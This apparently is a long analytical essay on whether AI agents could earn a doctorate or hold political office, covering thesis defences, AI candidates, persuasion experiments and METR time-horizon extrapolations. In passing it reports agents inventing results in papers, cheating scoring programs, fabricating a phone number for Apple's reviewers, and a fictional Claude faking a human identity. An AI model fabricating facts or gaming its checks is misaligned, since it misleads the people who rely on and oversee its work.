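If a model can write an acceptable thesis, a thesis no longer shows much about the person who submits it. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, Lemire (2026) says he thinks someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks. Gowers's example of a thesis chapter produced in two hours makes this fairly believable for some areas of mathematics, but much less so for fields that need a laboratory.

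Six days later Lemire published a second post, *A thesis isn't enough for a PhD*. He describes the other requirements for the degree as rather undemanding, because the courses are relatively easy and few students fail the comprehensive examination. If he is right, the thesis used to be the main test, and a university that can no longer rely on it has to find another way to learn what the candidate can do.

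Valerie Storey, who works on doctoral education at Franklin University, argues in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis* (2026) that the oral defence has become too ceremonial, and that universities should return to something closer to the oral disputations of the Middle Ages. Examiners often ask confirmatory questions, which a candidate can answer by repeating the thesis. She wants exploratory questions, which show whether the candidate's understanding of the subject has changed. A confirmatory question might be "Which statistical test did you use?", and an exploratory one "What would you have concluded if your two datasets had disagreed?" Examiners would need training to tell deep understanding from a well-rehearsed summary. Storey's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether examiners can learn to do this.

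Some academics don't want to examine such theses. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (July 2025), a supervisor refused to take part where students use generative AI for their writing, though a good argument could still change the supervisor's mind. A common objection is that this policy is unfair to students whose first language isn't English. If many academics adopted it, a machine candidate might have trouble finding a committee.

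Nobody seems to have put a frontier model through the examination Storey describes in a real doctoral defence, with examiners who had the power to fail it. There are some reasons to expect it would do decently. Fortnow thought that GPT-5, a much weaker model than today's, would likely have passed an oral examination on two research papers. Flynn's admission interview shows that a voice generator is good enough for a spoken conversation with a panel. A model can also take in the whole thesis just before the examination, while a student has to rely on memory.

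Questions about judgement would be harder. An examiner of the agent's TabPFN paper would ask why a few failed signals rule out all the others. The agent could wrongly defend the conclusion or admit that its experiments didn't support it. Admitting this would be better, but the thesis would still need new experiments, and British examiners would probably ask for major corrections or fail it. Good answers in a defence can't make up for bad research, so the result would depend mostly on the quality of the agent's research.

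A pass would also be harder to interpret for a model. One purpose of the British viva is to check that the candidate did the work, which is reasonable for people because it is very hard to answer detailed questions about a thesis somebody else wrote. A model could probably do it after a single reading. Its answers could show that it understands the thesis, or at least can discuss it well, without showing that it did the research. The stored record of the agent's actions would be much better evidence of authorship, and human candidates have nothing as complete. An examiner could also use the record to check for the invented results that turned up in so many agents' papers.

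A rigorous oral defence is a better test of a person who submits a machine's thesis than of the machine itself. For example, the person may not know why one experiment used a smaller sample, while the machine can check its notes.

### What the rules would forbid

Existing rules deal mainly with students who use AI, and many of them are vague. Gross and colleagues collected policy documents from 146 of the most research-intensive American universities and found few that explicitly cover dissertation research. An academic writing in Times Higher Education's *PhD students are let down by sector's silence on ChatGPT misuse* thought it made sense to treat unquoted ChatGPT text as plagiarism, but had never seen anyone mention the idea. The academic also recalls a colleague who had transformed an area of plant biology and remarked that ChatGPT's output on it "sounds like me". Under a strict reading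 of plagiarism, a machine candidate would likewise have to credit the people whose wording it had picked up in training.

Weinberg advises departments that want to restrict AI to do so now, before its use becomes normal. He expects deans to ask why they should pay a student to write for several years when AI could finish the dissertation in months or even weeks. He also doubts whether departments can write rules separating acceptable from unacceptable uses, or enforce them.

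A thesis must be the candidate's own work, so a machine could not get a doctorate through a human proxy, someone who holds the legal position while an AI system makes the decisions. If a person enrolled and let an agent do everything, the university would see this as misconduct by the student, and the agent would get no degree. But the requirement doesn't obviously exclude a machine that enrols under its own name and submits its own research. The examiners would then worry about how much the people around it had contributed. For example, they would have to ask about Kristler and Ratajczyk's choice of images for Flynn.

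Enrolment is the bigger obstacle. A student normally has to prove who they are, agree to the university's regulations, pay fees and accept discipline. A program can't sign a contract or owe money in its own name, so a person or company would have to do both for it. Robbins's imaginary Claude got around this by inventing a human identity, which would be fraud. Flynn applied openly as an AI and got in, but only because Vienna's rules had a gap and the department was willing to use it. Another university could close a similar gap by adding one line to its admission rules.

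A university that wanted to admit machines would also have to decide what it had admitted. Flynn consists of several tools, and its makers could replace its language model at any time while keeping its name and memory. They would almost certainly do so during a four-year doctorate, since a frontier model from 2025 is already far behind the current ones. The model that answered the examiners' questions might then have done none of the research in the thesis, and the university would need a rule for deciding whether Flynn was still the same student.

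## Could a model run for office?

A university can change its own rules to admit a machine, but election law decides who may run for office. An eligible candidate still has to get onto the ballot, form a platform, persuade voters, win and then govern.

A language model can fill in nomination papers, write policies, answer voters' questions and work out how to vote on a bill. But someone with legal standing has to sign the papers, take the seat and cast the vote, so the best-known AI candidates have relied on human proxies. Winning depends on how voters judge the campaign and on whether they want such a candidate at all.

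### Eligibility and the ballot

Victor Miller, who worked for the public library in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor in 2024 with a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. He called it VIC, for "Virtual Integrated Citizen", and filed papers asking for its name to appear on the ballot, according to CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024).

Wyoming officials kept VIC off the ballot. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) quotes two slightly different legal reasons. The secretary of state, Chuck Gray, said that a candidate must be a "qualified elector", which "necessitates being a real person". The county clerk, Debra Lee, said that VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter. Miller's own name went on the ballot instead. Neither reason concerns ability, so a much better model would also have been barred.

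Colombian law doesn't let non-humans register as candidates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*. For the March 2026 elections, the team behind an AI system called Gaitana IA registered Carlos Redondo, an engineer, for the Senate and Luz Rincón, a sociologist, for the House of Representatives. Voters could still pick "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI, on the ballot.

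In a similar case in Britain, UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* lists a candidate as "AI, Steve", with AI as the surname. The candidate was Steve Endacott, a businessman who would have taken the seat himself if elected. A ballot can therefore show an AI's name even when the law recognises only a person as the candidate.

Getting onto the ballot can also take public support. *Synthetic political actors* (Malý, Sandri and Barberà, 2026) compares ten AI candidates and parties in different countries. One, a Danish party headed by a chatbot called Leader Lars, never reached the ballot because it didn't collect enough signatures. British candidates have to pay a deposit, which they lose if they get 5% of the vote or less, as Endacott did.

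An AI candidate also depends on the company that runs its model. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off VIC because its rules prohibited political campaigning. Thier reports that Miller quickly built a second version on the same service that worked just as well. But a company that enforced its rules more carefully could end such a campaign at any time.

### Who decided the positions

The three systems decided on policies in very different ways, and their human proxies kept different amounts of control.

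VIC came closest to having a model make the decisions. Miller said that he would be its "meat avatar" and let it do "100% of the voting", according to Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office*. He described its politics as pragmatic and centrist, about what he expected from a mainstream OpenAI model. VIC's platform was probably little more than GPT-4's usual answers to political questions. Miller would still have had a lot of influence as mayor, because he could have decided which problems to bring to the chatbot, how to describe them and whether to ask again if he disliked the answer.

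AI Steve was a voice chatbot made by Endacott's company, Neural Voice. Voters could talk to it online, ask about its policies and suggest their own. It could transcribe and summarise up to 10,000 conversations at once, and Endacott planned to use the summaries to decide what to support. He promised to vote as AI Steve directed even when he disagreed. But according to a statement to voters in Democracy Club's *AI Steve*, he created many of the initial policies, now lived in Rochdale, in the north of England, and had limited time to talk to people in Brighton. He called the AI a "copilot" that would connect politicians to voters, not replace them.

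Gaitana left the decisions to its users. If a 200-page bill came before Congress, the system would turn it into a few simple pictures with the key facts. Members of the Zenú, an Indigenous people on the Caribbean coast, would then vote yes or no, and Gaitana would adopt any position that got more than 50% of the vote. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Gaitana's platform came from the views of over 10,000 online users.

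In *Gaitana IA* (Acosta, 2026), the project's co-founder, Natalia Aase, gives a somewhat different account. She said that at least 100 people had to approve a decision, and that the people in Congress would then "decide the direction of the proposed laws". That seems to give the proxies more freedom than a binding vote would. Aase also said that Gaitana was not generative AI like ChatGPT, and that it only organised what users told it. If so, its campaign tested online direct democracy and had very little to do with frontier models.

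Voters had to take these promises on trust. None of the three won, so nobody found out whether a proxy would vote according to a machine's output when he or she disagreed with it.

### Can a model persuade voters?

The best evidence on a model's ability to run for office concerns persuasion, because researchers can test it without putting anyone on a ballot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten messages with a model. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

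The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by almost 12 points on average. Chatting with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

In the experiments, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to give facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is reassuring if you worry about bots that exploit personal data. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

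Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether models could change people's candidate preferences, which is closer to winning votes than changing their views on an issue. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do. Models moved Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

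Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the results would hold in a real campaign. The models also argued for human politicians, and arguing for their own election would be harder.

Neither of these studies shows whether models are better at persuasion than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this question with 18,978 conversations about British policy and charitable giving. Participants weren't told whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

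| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models seem to have won mainly by writing faster and at greater length. They replied almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

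In another of the experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers again asked participants in the policy experiments for their opinions, usually about ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A campaign could hold the conversations shortly before the election, but an elected politician has to keep people's support for years.

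Participants in these experiments were also paid, and they exchanged typed messages with a stranger for about 15 minutes. Hackenburg and Wagner's team did not test politicians, face-to-face conversation or persuaders the audience already knew and trusted. The studies are strong evidence that models can argue well in text, which is one part of a candidate's job.

### AI in the 2026 American campaigns

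Real voters rarely give a campaign fifteen minutes. A growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections, but few people took part, according to the campaigns' figures.

Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Vector Political, which sells such systems, told her that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By July, the company had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages.

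A race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court gives a similar ratio. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a group supporting Chris Taylor, the Democratic-aligned candidate, hired the company Convos to text more than a million voters, which led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Even if one conversation in ten had changed a vote, which is a generous guess, Taylor would have gained about 1,000 votes from a million people. She won by a large margin, so the texts probably didn't decide the result.

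Campaign bots may also be less persuasive than the models in the experiments. Convos recommends that bots write one sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Short messages probably get more replies, but they contain less information, and the volume of information seems to have given the models their advantage over human experts.

Some campaigns use chatbots mainly to hear what voters think. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to hear from more voters. These chatbots work from material the campaign has approved, so people still choose the positions. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive groups, told Javaid that the risks outweigh the benefits because voters can get a bot to say horrific things in the candidate's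 voice. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that voters are texting with a machine.

In September 2026 the activist Aaron Day launched StarkFreedom, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections independently of the candidates). *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that AI would handle its research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations. StarkFreedom planned to spend up to $2.5 million on third-party candidates in four Senate races to take votes from Republicans. This avoids the eligibility problem, because a super PAC isn't a candidate. But Day chose the goal and the method himself, and those decisions would have been the best evidence of a model's political judgement.

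### How many people voted for them

AI candidates have done badly, even though models argue well. The table gives the results for VIC, AI Steve and Gaitana, and for three other projects from Malý and colleagues' comparison.

| AI candidate | Election | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, 2024 (primary) | 327 of 11,036 (3.0%) | 4th of 6 |
| AI Steve | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | 179 of 52,363 (0.3%) | 8th of 8 |
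| Gaitana IA | Colombian Congress, 2026 | under 3,000 (under 2% of votes for the Indigenous seat) | not elected |
| Lex AI | São Paulo city council | 627 | not elected |
| AI Mayor | Governor of Tokyo, 2024 | 2,761 | 17th of 56 |
| AI Anno | Governor of Tokyo, 2024 | 154,638 | 5th of 56 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the proxies would have done without the AI. A rough comparison is possible for Endacott, who had stood as a Conservative in a 2022 local election in Rochdale. Democracy Club records that he got 487 votes and came last there too. The two elections are too different for this comparison to measure the effect of the AI, but he was not a popular candidate before he used a chatbot.

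Miller may have done better with VIC than he would have alone. He got 327 votes, and most must have come from strangers, since he told Thier that he had only a handful of family and friends. A library worker without a chatbot would hardly have made national headlines. The result contradicted the media scholar David Karpf, who had called AI candidacies a gimmick and told CNN before the vote that "no one is going to vote for an AI chatbot to run a city", though some voters may have meant their vote as a joke or a protest.

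Gaitana had over 10,000 online users but received fewer than 3,000 votes. Some users may have been too young to vote or have lived elsewhere, and others may have been willing to give their opinions on a website without wanting it to represent them in Congress.

The most useful comparison is between the two Tokyo candidates, because they ran in the same election. Michihito Matsuda's AI Mayor project presents the AI as the political actor and the human candidate as its legal stand-in. Takahiro Anno used AI to collect voters' concerns and answer their questions, but did not suggest that it should replace human judgement. Anno got 56 times as many votes as Matsuda and later founded a party, Team Mirai, which won 11 seats in Japan's House of Representatives in 2026. The gap in votes fits the idea that voters much prefer a politician who uses AI to one who promises to obey it, but it doesn't measure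 distrust of machines, because the two men differed in many other ways.

Other politicians have won using AI as a tool. Jason Palmer, a little-known challenger to Joe Biden, used AI avatars heavily in his campaign and won the 2024 Democratic primary in American Samoa, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025).

### Office without a campaign

In September 2025 the Albanian government, without asking voters, gave ministerial rank to Diella, a chatbot that had started out helping people use the state's online services. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. As a minister, Diella was supposed to fight corruption in the awarding of state contracts to private companies.

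Comparing bids against published criteria would be a reasonable test of part of a minister's job, because it is mostly reading and judgement, and researchers could check the decisions against those of human officials. But there seems to be no public record of a contract that Diella awarded by itself, so it is hard to say whether it has governed anything. Hasanaliaj (2026) asks in *Albania's AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape a government's decisions.

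Prosecutors are now investigating the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders, the kind of corruption Diella was meant to prevent, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the case had spread to the former head of the state intelligence service, who faces charges of corruption and money laundering. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which goes further than the investigation has established so far.

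The allegations concern people and don't show that Diella made a bad decision, but they do reveal a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible machine minister. A model can't take a cash bribe, but an official who controls its instructions could tell it to favour certain companies, and one who controls its data could hide a competing bid. Malý and colleagues make a similar point about AI candidates, whose designers keep control of the system while voters see only the chatbot.

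### What the campaigns left untested

The attempts showed fairly clearly that Wyoming and Colombia do not let a machine run for office, though a willing person can quickly get around this by signing the forms. They were also a rough test of whether voters would choose an unknown person who promised to obey a chatbot, and most would not. A defeat caused by the law or by distrust is little evidence of what a model can do.

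The VIC and Gaitana campaigns hardly tested a model's ability. VIC ran on GPT-4, which is far behind current models, and Gaitana apparently did not use a language model to reach its positions. People also did most of the campaigning. Miller decided to run, filed the papers, spoke to reporters and rebuilt VIC when OpenAI shut it down. A modern agent could probably have done some of this, but no one seems to have given one a budget, a consenting proxy and several months to plan a campaign, raise money and respond to a rival's attacks.

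Governing has been tested even less. A mayor has to negotiate with people who want different things and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions that turn out badly. A chatbot that answers one policy question at a time does neither. The models in the persuasion experiments were much newer and showed skill, but each conversation lasted only minutes, and the model never had to keep a promise to a voter.

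## How long a task can agents complete, and does that predict a PhD?

Nobody has given an agent the years a doctorate takes, or the months a campaign takes. Researchers can still estimate whether agents could do work that long by measuring the longest tasks they complete now and extending the trend. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

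### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right.

METR first pays professionals to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and try to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4.

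Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks. Each task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

Next, an agent makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers check the records for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. If p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task in minutes, the formula is:

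ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is higher for more capable models, and β is the amount the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β) minutes, which is always shorter.

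*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), for example, cites figures from METR's report on GPT-5 that give the model a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. This gives a β of about 0.56, so doubling a task's length cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. On the same curve, its 95% horizon would be under four minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the answer a lot.

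A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

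### The latest figures

In early 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for the best models, such as OpenAI's o3. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

METR then began to run out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to include 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them. By May it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

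METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, understandably, since paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive.

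The horizon grew from 110 minutes to 40 hours in about a year and a half. That is about four and a half doublings, or one about every four months, which fits the earlier figures fairly well. It also grew faster than some careful forecasters expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

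### Extending the trend to a doctorate

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks of a full working year, 2,000 hours, and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast. A doctorate that takes five such years is a 10,000-hour task, 250 times the current horizon of about 40 hours. Reaching it would take about eight doublings, or 29 months at 3.6 months each.

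The table shows how the date changes with the doubling time and the required chance of success. It starts from November 2026 and assumes that the chance of success falls with task length as quickly as it did for GPT-5.

| Required chance of success | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | April 2029 | July 2031 |
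| 80% | 10.4 | January 2030 | December 2032 |
| 95% | 13.2 | November 2030 | July 2034 |

The exact length of a doctorate and errors in the current horizon have little effect on the dates. A three-year British doctorate takes about 6,000 hours, which brings the dates forward by less than three months at the faster pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's older results with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the faster dates by a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its better people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

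A bigger problem is that a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from how often different models solved it. Difficulty generally rises with the time a human needs, but it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty has similar flat stretches, or unusually steep ones, between a week and five years.

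The shape of the curve is also uncertain at such lengths. A logistic curve with a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope gives today's best models about a 1% chance of completing a single 10,000-hour task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines another possibility, that success has a half-life, so the chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. An agent with a 40-hour half-life has a 50% chance at 40 hours and a 25% chance at 80 hours. A 10,000-hour task lasts 250 half-lives, so the chance would be less than one in 10^75. Both curves pass through 50% at 40 hours, and nobody has results from tasks long enough to show which is closer to the truth for a doctorate.

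### Fifty pieces and a supervisor

It may be wrong to treat a doctorate as one 10,000-hour task, because a supervisor regularly reads the student's drafts, points out mistakes and suggests what to try next. An agent that gets the same help might only need to work well on its own between meetings.

METR's definition of a task allows for this. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on each other, as when a programmer's fix for one fault in a complex system reveals the next.

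Suppose a doctorate splits into 50 pieces of about a month each, and an agent has a 95% chance of completing any one of them. If the pieces are independent, its chance of completing all 50 is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. If a supervisor catches every failure and allows one retry, a piece fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance of completing all 50 then rises to 0.9975^50, or 88%.

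Splitting a supervised doctorate into month-long pieces would bring the date forward by only about six weeks, because the agent must complete each piece with 95% reliability. If each piece takes 200 hours, the agent needs a 95% horizon of 200 hours. With GPT-5's slope, this corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 7,400 hours, nearly as long as the whole doctorate.

Allowing more retries would help much more. If the doctorate is divided into 250 week-long pieces, an agent with today's horizon should have about an even chance of completing each one. It would need two attempts per piece on average, so it could finish after about 500 attempts. On these assumptions, an agent could start a supervised doctorate today.

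The assumptions are quite unrealistic, though. For one thing, a retry doesn't help if the agent fails the same task every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. If the agent failed a third of the week-long pieces every time, as GPT-5 did with a third of the two-hour tasks, more than 80 of the 250 pieces would never get done.

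The 50-piece calculation is just as sensitive to this. If half of the 5% failure rate comes from pieces the agent can never do, the chance of completing all 50 with one retry each falls from 88% to 27%.

The supervisor would also have to be unusually good at catching failures. If they miss one failure in five, and retries are otherwise as effective as before, the chance that all 50 pieces are right is 55%. A missed failure can spoil later pieces too, as Claude's wrong central formula did in Schwartz's physics project.

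Other simplifications make the calculation too pessimistic. Real theses survive failed experiments. If this one could do without any five of its 50 pieces, the agent would have a 96% chance of finishing without retries. But a student can't drop the main result as easily as a side experiment.

Someone also has to divide up the project. A supervisor who could write 50 well-specified assignments in advance would already have done much of the research design that a doctorate is supposed to test. Nobody could write all 50 in advance, because the results of the first year determine what is worth doing in the second. If the agent chooses the assignments itself and revises them as it learns, that planning is a long task whose parts depend on each other.

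### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are also tidier than research. METR designed them so that a newcomer could do them without knowing a project's history and a program could score the results. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covered the overall quality of the work. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A horizon two orders of magnitude (100 times) shorter would need about 6.6 more doublings to reach the same length, which would delay the dates in the table by about two years at the faster pace and almost four at the slower one.

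For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human may be nearly useless as a measure of how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian mention that it barely predicted success when METR tested models on understanding videos. Another group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model can fail at a ten-minute task and succeed at a ten-hour one in the same field, its time horizon in that field is a poor guide to which tasks it can complete.

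METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers decided whether they could use the designs. None was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier. A doubling time for judgement would probably be the most useful number for predicting whether a model could earn a doctorate, but there are too few of these tasks to calculate one.

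One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train models on results that a program can check, as OpenAI did with proofs, while it can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

METR has seen the same difference in individual models. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, but specifically on tasks with checkable answers.

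*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that AI companies have begun to publish on the work their own employees give to models. Faisal gives the 80% horizons from this comparison as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimates that METR's trend would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. Reaching 10,000 hours from 16 minutes takes about 15 doublings, instead of 10.4. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, an agent would have an 80% chance of completing a doctorate in mid-2031 instead of January 2030. Even that date may be too early, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

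Naam's comparison has weaknesses too. He had to use a general index of benchmark scores to estimate what METR would have measured for these models. Some of the requests inside the companies may also have been impossible, or so badly explained that a skilled person would have failed. But a doctorate includes some such problems, and a student has to recognise them.

### Long tasks outside METR's suite

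A separate way to test the trend is to look at what agents have done on long tasks in more realistic settings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples and adds a new one. Costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to task difficulty.

Some of the most impressive examples are in software. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the result could compile the core of the Linux operating system. A month earlier, Wilson Lin of the company Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents work on a web browser, and in a week they wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser could show simple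 websites but was far from ready for real users.

Both projects would take a person far longer than the roughly half-day horizons METR was measuring at the time. This suggests that agents can go well beyond their measured horizon if people organise the work and the results are easy to check. A compiler suits agents especially well because programmers already have large test suites that show which parts don't work yet, while nothing similar exists for a research question.

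Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could also handle the administrative work of releasing software by telling one to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, the agent had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through Apple's review.

The agent succeeded, and Apple published the app. A person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where it had stored login details, and the researchers think this was avoidable. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for developing and submitting the app and nearly all the rest was for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent found a cheaper way to work during the run, without anyone telling it to.

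This is good evidence that an agent can get a project through an institution's procedures, which a doctorate and a candidacy both require. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because the app was simple and much of the time was spent waiting. The experiment was also run only once, so it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. An invented phone number did no harm here, but on a candidate's nomination papers it could be serious.

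The Remote Labor Index covers many more projects. It tests agents on freelance jobs that clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

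This is extremely fast progress on work that people pay for. But GPT-6 Astra's success rate in the same results is only about 21%, although METR's update puts its horizon at about a week. Unless most of the freelance projects take a professional more than a week, METR's curve would predict a success rate above 50%. The difference fits METR's warning that agents do worse when the overall quality of the work counts.

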